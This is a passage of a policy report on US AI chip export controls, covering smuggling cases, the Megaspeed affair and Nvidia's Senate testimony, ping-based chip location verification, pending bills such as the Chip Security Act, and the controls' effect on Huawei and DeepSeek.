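Investigators in California compared an exporter's export records with the payments it received. The exporter had declared more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies did not appear to have paid for them. The money had come from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company. The payments indicated who the real customer was, even though the export records gave a false location for the chips.

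Payments from China were also important in the Florida and Texas cases. Prosecutors in Florida cited nearly $3.9 million in transfers to a company they described as a front. According to the indictment, the first two shipments in that case reached China before agents stopped two more. In Texas, investigators traced more than $50 million back to China. The Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner admitted to smuggling and illegal exports. Theirs was the only one of these schemes to have produced a guilty plea by the time of the announcement.

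The New York case is by far the largest and the most troubling for anyone who relies on inspections. All three defendants had connections to the American server maker Super Micro, which one of them co-founded. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and passed many of them on to China, while those involved used non-working copies to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. If that is true, the auditors visited the right place and saw what looked like the right number of machines, but were wrong about where the real ones were.

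Courts outside the United States have taken up similar cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment in transactions worth about $390 million. Singapore can bring such a case under its own fraud law, without enforcing an American export rule.

The smugglers in these cases allegedly lied about where the goods were going or who was buying them, which no one could check from an H100's data sheet. None of the cases depended on whether a chip exceeded the thresholds in 3A090. The Sophgo affair came closer, because TSMC could not easily determine a chip's performance from its design, but the central question was still whether Sophgo was ordering the dies for Huawei.

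The cases don't show what share of smuggling the government catches, either. More prosecutions may mean better enforcement, more smuggling, or both. The two departments also point out that Commerce's monetary penalties across all export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the previous administration. A few large settlements can produce such an increase, so it is weak evidence of how likely a chip smuggler is to get caught.

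### Megaspeed's change of owner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The company's later history matters because BIS announced a headquarters test for Chinese-owned companies abroad on 17 October 2023.

About three weeks after the announcement, Megaspeed changed owners. McGuire, relying on New York Times reporting, says a holding entity owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was running Megaspeed, transferred it to a newly created company based in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. If those dates are right, the transfer took place before the new test took effect in mid-November.

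On paper, Megaspeed was now a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, so sellers could supply it without a licence. Changing owners is legal, and companies often reorganise in response to new rules, but it mattered whether control had really passed to the new owner. A shareholder register cannot show this if someone else decides what the company buys and who pays for it.

The company did not look like a large buyer of AI chips. McGuire writes that it had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Alibaba then committed to becoming its main customer, and the company raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips.

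Reports differ on how much Megaspeed bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of at least $4.8 billion in equipment purchases by one Megaspeed affiliate. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes records seen by Reuters that cover $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware and $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit.

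The larger figure may include orders that were never delivered, or equipment that appears in more than one deal. At $50,000 a chip, $13.3 billion would pay for about 266,000 chips, nearly twice the middle CNAS estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. But the chips would count as diverted only if they went to China or if Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company.

Alibaba's deposits also do not establish whether Megaspeed diverted chips. If Megaspeed was independent, kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, it was using the gap in the rules on rented computing power, which BIS left open until November 2026. That explanation would not apply if the deposits had bought Alibaba control of the company.

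Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That investment does not prove that China controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips. But together with the recent change of owner and the lack of money, it should have been enough for a careful seller to demand evidence of who controlled the company before shipping anything.

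### The visit of June 2025

Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

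Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in the same month as the visit. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that the decision followed Nvidia's own inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia see some of the equipment (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Megaspeed's reluctance to show a machine does not prove that the machine was missing or fake, since the company could have been protecting another customer's equipment. But Nvidia's visits were supposed to establish where the chips were, and afterward Nvidia evidently still had enough doubt to give up a very large customer. The government has not published the results of its own visit.

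Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia. Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from companies that had bought them from Nvidia, and those sellers had no public warning about Megaspeed. BIS could have warned them by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. It filed the rule on 23 November 2026 for publication in the Federal Register on 25 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the document. The rule lists seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone sending them an item subject to the EAR now needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

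BIS cited a significant risk of diversion as its reason but did not say that any had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a CNBC report cited by Bot Mutiny. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision. Megaspeed had earlier said that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that reports about its business were not based on verifiable evidence.

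Officials may have had good reasons to wait, since a public listing can prompt suspects to destroy records or move equipment. But the legal standard for a listing is much lower than for a conviction, and the suspicious activity that led to the investigation dated from 2024. The delay left every seller other than Nvidia to discover the risk alone. The delay is hard to defend unless it greatly helped the criminal investigation, and no charges against Megaspeed had become public by the start of December 2026.

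There is also a dispute about whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. In that account, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over.

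Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts affected the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). A company may talk to the officials investigating it, and its lawyers usually do. The public record does not yet show whether those contacts slowed the investigation.

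Singapore is also still investigating. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American controls. His government had reason to cooperate even before the listing, because BIS had just made Singapore one of five countries where most AI chip shipments need a licence.

### Chinese-owned companies inside the United States

One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur has been on the BIS Entity List since 2023. McGuire suggests that Aivres may have been among the companies that continued to supply Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped. Stanciuc describes records that include an $804 million order from an Inspur-linked supplier for systems with the GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell products.

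Nvidia and its partners could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because Aivres was in the United States, and a delivery between two American addresses is not an export. The headquarters test would stop a shipment to an Inspur subsidiary in Malaysia, but it does not apply when an Inspur subsidiary takes delivery in California.

The Entity List does not solve the problem of US buyers who export chips unlawfully, because Congress authorised BIS to list foreign persons. The suspended ownership rule would not either, since BIS wrote it for foreign affiliates of listed companies. A domestic sale can still be illegal if the seller knows that the buyer will export the goods unlawfully, but an honest seller may not know.

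In 2024, an American distributor could sell servers to a Chinese-owned company in California without a licence because the sale was domestic. That company could then sell them to a firm in Singapore without a licence, provided the firm had no Chinese parent. Officials had in effect left the hardest check, whether the Singapore firm was truly independent, to a company whose own parent they did not trust.

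The November 2026 rule partly closes this route by requiring a Chinese-owned company in California to get a licence before sending the servers to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so officials can examine the buyer first. The company can still buy the chips and use them or rent them out in the United States. McGuire calls this a loophole and wants the government to close it.

Closing this gap would be harder than rewriting a threshold because BIS would have to regulate sales within the United States based on who owns the buyer, which it has little clear authority to do. Every American distributor would need to trace its domestic customers' ownership, including customers with a few Chinese investors and no connection to smuggling. Congress could decide this is worth the effort for large orders of the fastest chips, since those involve few buyers and a lot of money.

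### Jensen Huang before the Senate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses end-use checks to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, but it has few staff abroad to carry them out. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, noted that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

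"Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Jensen Huang told Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, according to the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He blamed leaks in a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies. He argued that Nvidia could obey every rule and still not stop leaks further down the chain.

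He conceded less about Megaspeed. He testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China. When Senator Ruben Gallego pressed him on who had owned the company in 2023, he said he had never heard of Alice Huang's holding company and remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to Decoding Fox News. He added that Nvidia had not stopped the sales because of the company's ownership.

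Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he gave assurances that there was no evidence of diversion and that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She said those chips were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. He replied that his statement "was not a lie" because it reflected what he believed.

Warren and Jensen Huang were partly arguing about different things. Warren wanted to know where the chips were, while Huang talked about what he knew or believed. The difference matters greatly under the EAR because a seller's duties often depend on what it knew, though a company cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Nvidia's best evidence is that it inspected the sites and stopped selling when it became uneasy. However, it certified a company that had almost no money, days after a change of owner, and stopped selling only after the government had asked for its sales records.

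McGuire thinks the hearings revealed "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, whether or not investigators find that it knew of any diversion. That judgement seems fair for Nvidia's decision to accept Megaspeed as a customer in 2023, if the reported facts are correct, but less clearly fair for the chips that reached Megaspeed later through other sellers. Nvidia could have pressed its customers to stop supplying Megaspeed, but the government, not Nvidia, had the authority to forbid those sales.

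The Megaspeed case involves three facts that a chip's specification does not cover: who controls the buyer, where the chips are, and how they are used. In 2023, sellers did not establish who controlled Megaspeed, and in 2025 inspectors apparently could not account for all of its chips. Alibaba's use of any computing power it rented mattered less at the time, because the rules allowed most rentals.

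Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Jensen Huang conceded in his testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share more information with the government.

The senators want more documents and more witnesses. Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas for board members. The committee also plans to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the investigation and waited 17 months to list Megaspeed. It has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

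## Chip location checks and the bills before Congress, 2024 to 2026

To find out whether a chip exported to Malaysia is still there, American officials have to ask its owner or visit. Since 2024 some researchers and members of Congress have proposed another method: the chip replies to a signal, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Nvidia now offers software that does something similar. In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring checks on exported AI chips, though not necessarily by this method.

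### Measuring distance by delay

A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. The server checks the signature against its record of that chip's key and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds:

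Maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, since cables do not run straight and signing takes time. If the owner could use a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light, the limit would rise to about 1,500 km.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

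The server has to be near the place where the chip is supposed to be. If the only server were in Tokyo, about 5,300 km from Singapore, a chip in Johor would take more than 53 milliseconds to reply. A chip almost anywhere in eastern China could reply in that time. A slow reply alone also doesn't show that the chip is elsewhere, because the network may be busy, so the operator repeats the test and uses the fastest result.

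The check depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who extracted it from a chip in Shenzhen could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, and the chip would appear to be in Johor. The software that handles the exchange needs updates as people find flaws in it, and the chip needs a network connection.

A smuggler could disconnect a chip, and officials would have to decide which of the chips that had stopped reporting their location to investigate. If 2 per cent of 100,000 lawfully held chips were broken or offline at any time, and smugglers had disconnected another 500, officials would have to find those 500 among 2,500 chips that weren't reporting.

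Even a perfect location check, like a physical inspection, would not reveal a chip's owner, its remote users or their work. Megaspeed's chips would have passed if they had stayed in Southeast Asia, whoever controlled the company. But the check would have helped detect the non-working server copies allegedly used in the New York case, because they could not have produced a digital signature.

### From a 2024 proposal to Nvidia's software

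Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the idea for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argued that a delay-based check would be harder to fake than GPS and, though much less precise, good enough to enforce export controls. Their main finding was that developers could build it in software alone, soon and relatively cheaply. They also wanted a central registry of chips, since a regulator can't tell that a chip is missing without knowing where it should be.

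American investigators were meanwhile using a simpler method, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but investigators have to suspect the shipment before it leaves, and a smuggler who finds the device can throw it away.

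Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres. Customers install a program that reports on the health and inventory of their chips. It estimates location partly from how long it takes to reach Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters account in TechInformed. The service also offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and its software is unaltered.

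Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists attestation only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports monitoring but not attestation, and the still older A100 is not on the list of supported chips. These are the chips that prosecutors named in the California, Florida and Texas smuggling cases, so the strongest version of Nvidia's tool would not have covered them.

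On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

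That is the largest deployment so far, but it is a weak test. At $50,000 a chip, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would pay for about two million chips, so 100,000 chips is less than a week's sales. The customers also chose to install the software, which few smugglers would do. Nvidia has not announced how accurately the tool locates chips or whether it has detected any diversion. No one appears to have published a large trial in which people tried to defeat a delay-based check on AI chips.

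The fullest independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They preferred the delay-based check, which they call ping-based, to other ways of locating chips remotely, to inventory software and to inspections by video or post. They recommended physical inspections to follow up leads from the ping-based check.

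They concluded that such a system would help enforcement and make smuggling more expensive, but thought it had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. One is precision, which CSET estimates at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That distance corresponds to a timing error of only a third of a millisecond. A chip moved from an approved data centre to a Chinese-owned one in the same city could still appear to be in the right place.

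CSET also recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia currently runs its own, so it would be reporting on customers whose orders it wants to keep. Nvidia's record with Megaspeed supports the recommendation.

### Objections and replies

The Chinese government raised the best-known security objection. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20 and asked it to explain any "backdoor" (a hidden way into the chip) and supply documents. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

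Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any kill switch. When Nvidia announced its fleet software that December, it again told CNBC, "There is no kill switch", in a statement reposted by Vietnam Star.

China's questions are weak evidence of a flaw in the H20, because Beijing also wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The general concern is still reasonable, because any program that communicates with an outside server gives attackers a target, even though a delay-based check does not need to be able to switch a chip off. Nvidia has open-sourced its program, so customers can inspect the code, but they still have to trust the company with the data it receives.

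Buyers in friendly countries may have similar doubts. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether built-in controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether they would preserve global trust in American technology. American chips have few equals now, so most buyers would probably accept a location check. They would have more reason to refuse if a non-American supplier offered comparable chips without one.

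The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-leads the bill in the House, recalls the company's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which restates an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's claim that the method is possible, but the association is right that nobody has tested it properly.

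Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters answer that knowing the location would still be an improvement. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS also has few officers abroad, so location data would help it decide which buildings to visit first. Location checks are therefore worth having, although they are not enough on their own.

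IAPS called a software check relatively cheap, and CSET found the cost of a whole system "feasible but non-trivial". These views are closer than they seem, because a whole system also needs people to run the servers, keep the registry and inspect sites for chips that do not respond. Some sellers would welcome the check if it brought faster approval. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if doing so helped customers get chips.

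Location checks are harder to add to chips already abroad. Lawful owners can install new software, but anyone holding smuggled chips has no reason to. An update could not bring back the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may have taken to China, and it would not give an H100 the attestation functions of a Blackwell chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required a location check on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to PolicyRisk. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August extended the deadline to a year. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a still looser version to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

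| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | A mechanism for verifying location |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism for verifying location |
| June 2026 | One year | A mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |

The June text lets the Commerce Secretary choose among mechanisms and vary them by region and company. The options include ping-based checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips and still controls them securely. The Secretary could therefore carry out the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

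The wording also weakened between March and June. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress, so a Secretary who doubted the technology could recommend very little.

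Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The criticism is sound, because the text does not rule out announced audits, which would be vulnerable to the deception alleged in the New York case.

Huizenga's bill covers products listed under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z (encryption equipment that also meets the AI chip limits) and the related z paragraphs of the control list, plus functionally equivalent items. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, along with ordinary central processors and network switches. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has a high enough TPP to fall under 3A090 but would need no security mechanism because it is a gaming card. The bill therefore adopts both the control list's performance thresholds and the distinction based on a chip's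 intended market.

Several clauses address the industry's objections. The section does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The Secretary would have to study whether stronger mechanisms might slow chips down or create new vulnerabilities, and could waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American competitiveness. The Secretary would also have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

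The text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each product's location and current end user, and to demand this information from anyone involved in the product's design, sale or transfer. This record is close to the registry that Brass and Aarne proposed. It may prove more useful than the location check because officials could compare it with what they find, although the end-user entries would still depend largely on what companies reported.

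The requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. They do not cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese-owned company in California could receive chips without a security mechanism. Chips already installed abroad would be covered only if they changed hands or were put to a different use in a way that counted as a transfer.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

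The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress decide directly which chips China may not buy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version in January 2026, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has led the effort in the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the negotiated measure would bar companies, for a minimum of 18 months, from selling "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China or any other country of concern. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

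BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for Blackwell chips such as the B200, but it can change that policy by issuing a new rule, as it did for the H200. A statute would take the choice away from the administration for 18 months.

"Blackwell-calibre" describes a generation of products, not a performance threshold. The B200 combines two large dies. A version with one die would still be a Blackwell chip, but its TPP of about 18,000 and memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second would be below both limits BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. If Congress used BIS's numbers, Nvidia could design a product to fit under them, much as it did with the H20. If Congress named the generation instead, officials would have to decide which other companies' chips were comparable.

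The measure also includes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has asked Congress to give BIS's November rule on remote access a statutory basis, which would make the rule harder to challenge in court.

Nvidia has become more accommodating in general. In 2025 it lobbied successfully to keep a related measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill. But on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, it said it trusted Congress to decide which chips, and how many, companies may export to countries of concern. Nvidia's forecast includes no data-centre computing revenue from China, so a temporary ban would cost it little in the short run.

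McGuire expects Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year. According to Faisal, these are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. All three are to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's was stalled, according to MeriTalk. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three measures in a joint text. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, who had not previously signalled support, gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the text, which could differ from Huizenga's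 June version. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, issue draft regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. The ban on Blackwell-class sales would last until at least the middle of 2028.

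## What the controls did to Chinese AI development, 2022 to 2026

Congress is preparing stricter chip controls while experts still disagree about how far the existing ones have held back Chinese AI. By late 2026 China had far less AI computing power than the United States, but its best models were usually less than a year behind. The controls are based on the assumption that fewer fast chips mean less computing power, and therefore weaker and less dangerous models. There is good evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power, but it is less clear that they have made its models much weaker or reduced the danger from them.

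### China's share of AI computing power

Epoch AI uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who put China's share at 21 per cent and the United States' at 46 per cent. Those figures cover computing capacity in general, so they don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's.

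China's total computing power for AI is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems. Smuggled chips, whose number is an estimate, make up about a third of Epoch AI's total for China. That total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere. But even if China had twice as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates, the United States would have 3.6 times as much as China.

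The difference is also visible at individual sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite images. They used the units' cooling capacity to estimate how many chips the buildings could run. Their estimate was that Huawei was operating chips there equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

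### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Each is also much slower than Nvidia's chips, so Huawei will add computing power equal to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the roughly 23 million that Nvidia will add.

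The newest Ascend, the 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 8,000, which is half that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and lower than the roughly 12,000 of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to 400. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whereas Huawei now relies much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Large dies are more likely to contain defects, which makes them expensive to produce on a less mature process. Losing TSMC therefore seems to have reduced the performance of Huawei's chips as well as their supply.

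Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on a mixture of sources:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

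These are forecasts, and Chinese memory makers could expand faster than Epoch AI assumes. But the gap is wide enough to survive large errors.

### Joining weaker chips together

According to TechCentral, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in 2025 that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions because Huawei could match its rivals by linking many chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 has 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack.

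Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and a B200 at about 2.5:

CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100s

NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100s

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack about 145.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 292 | 180 |
| Electricity | 559 kW | 145 kW |
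| Electricity per H100 of computing power | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei's system has about 1.6 times the computing power but uses nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption mainly adds expense. The shortage of chips is harder to overcome, because linking chips together does not increase the supply. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill about 1,100 of these systems.

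Linking chips helps a developer use them efficiently on one large job. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, but they cannot all communicate at full speed at once, and data sent to a distant chip may be delayed. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how much this matters. Still, CloudMatrix is a working example of the weakness of limits on individual chips.

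### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2.8 million chip-hours

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. On many tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models of the time. Many commentators took this as proof that the chip controls had failed.

In its technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the slower-connected version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours:

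2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that came to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may also have benefited indirectly from computing that OpenAI had paid for.

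The final run was still very efficient. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which reduced delays from the H800's slower connections.

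V3 is therefore strong evidence that the October 2022 definition left a good training chip on sale. It offers little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes the delay of DeepSeek's next model to the use of Huawei chips.

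DeepSeek reportedly still plans to use Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. They would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and would take half of the 2026 output that Epoch AI estimates for that chip.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months.

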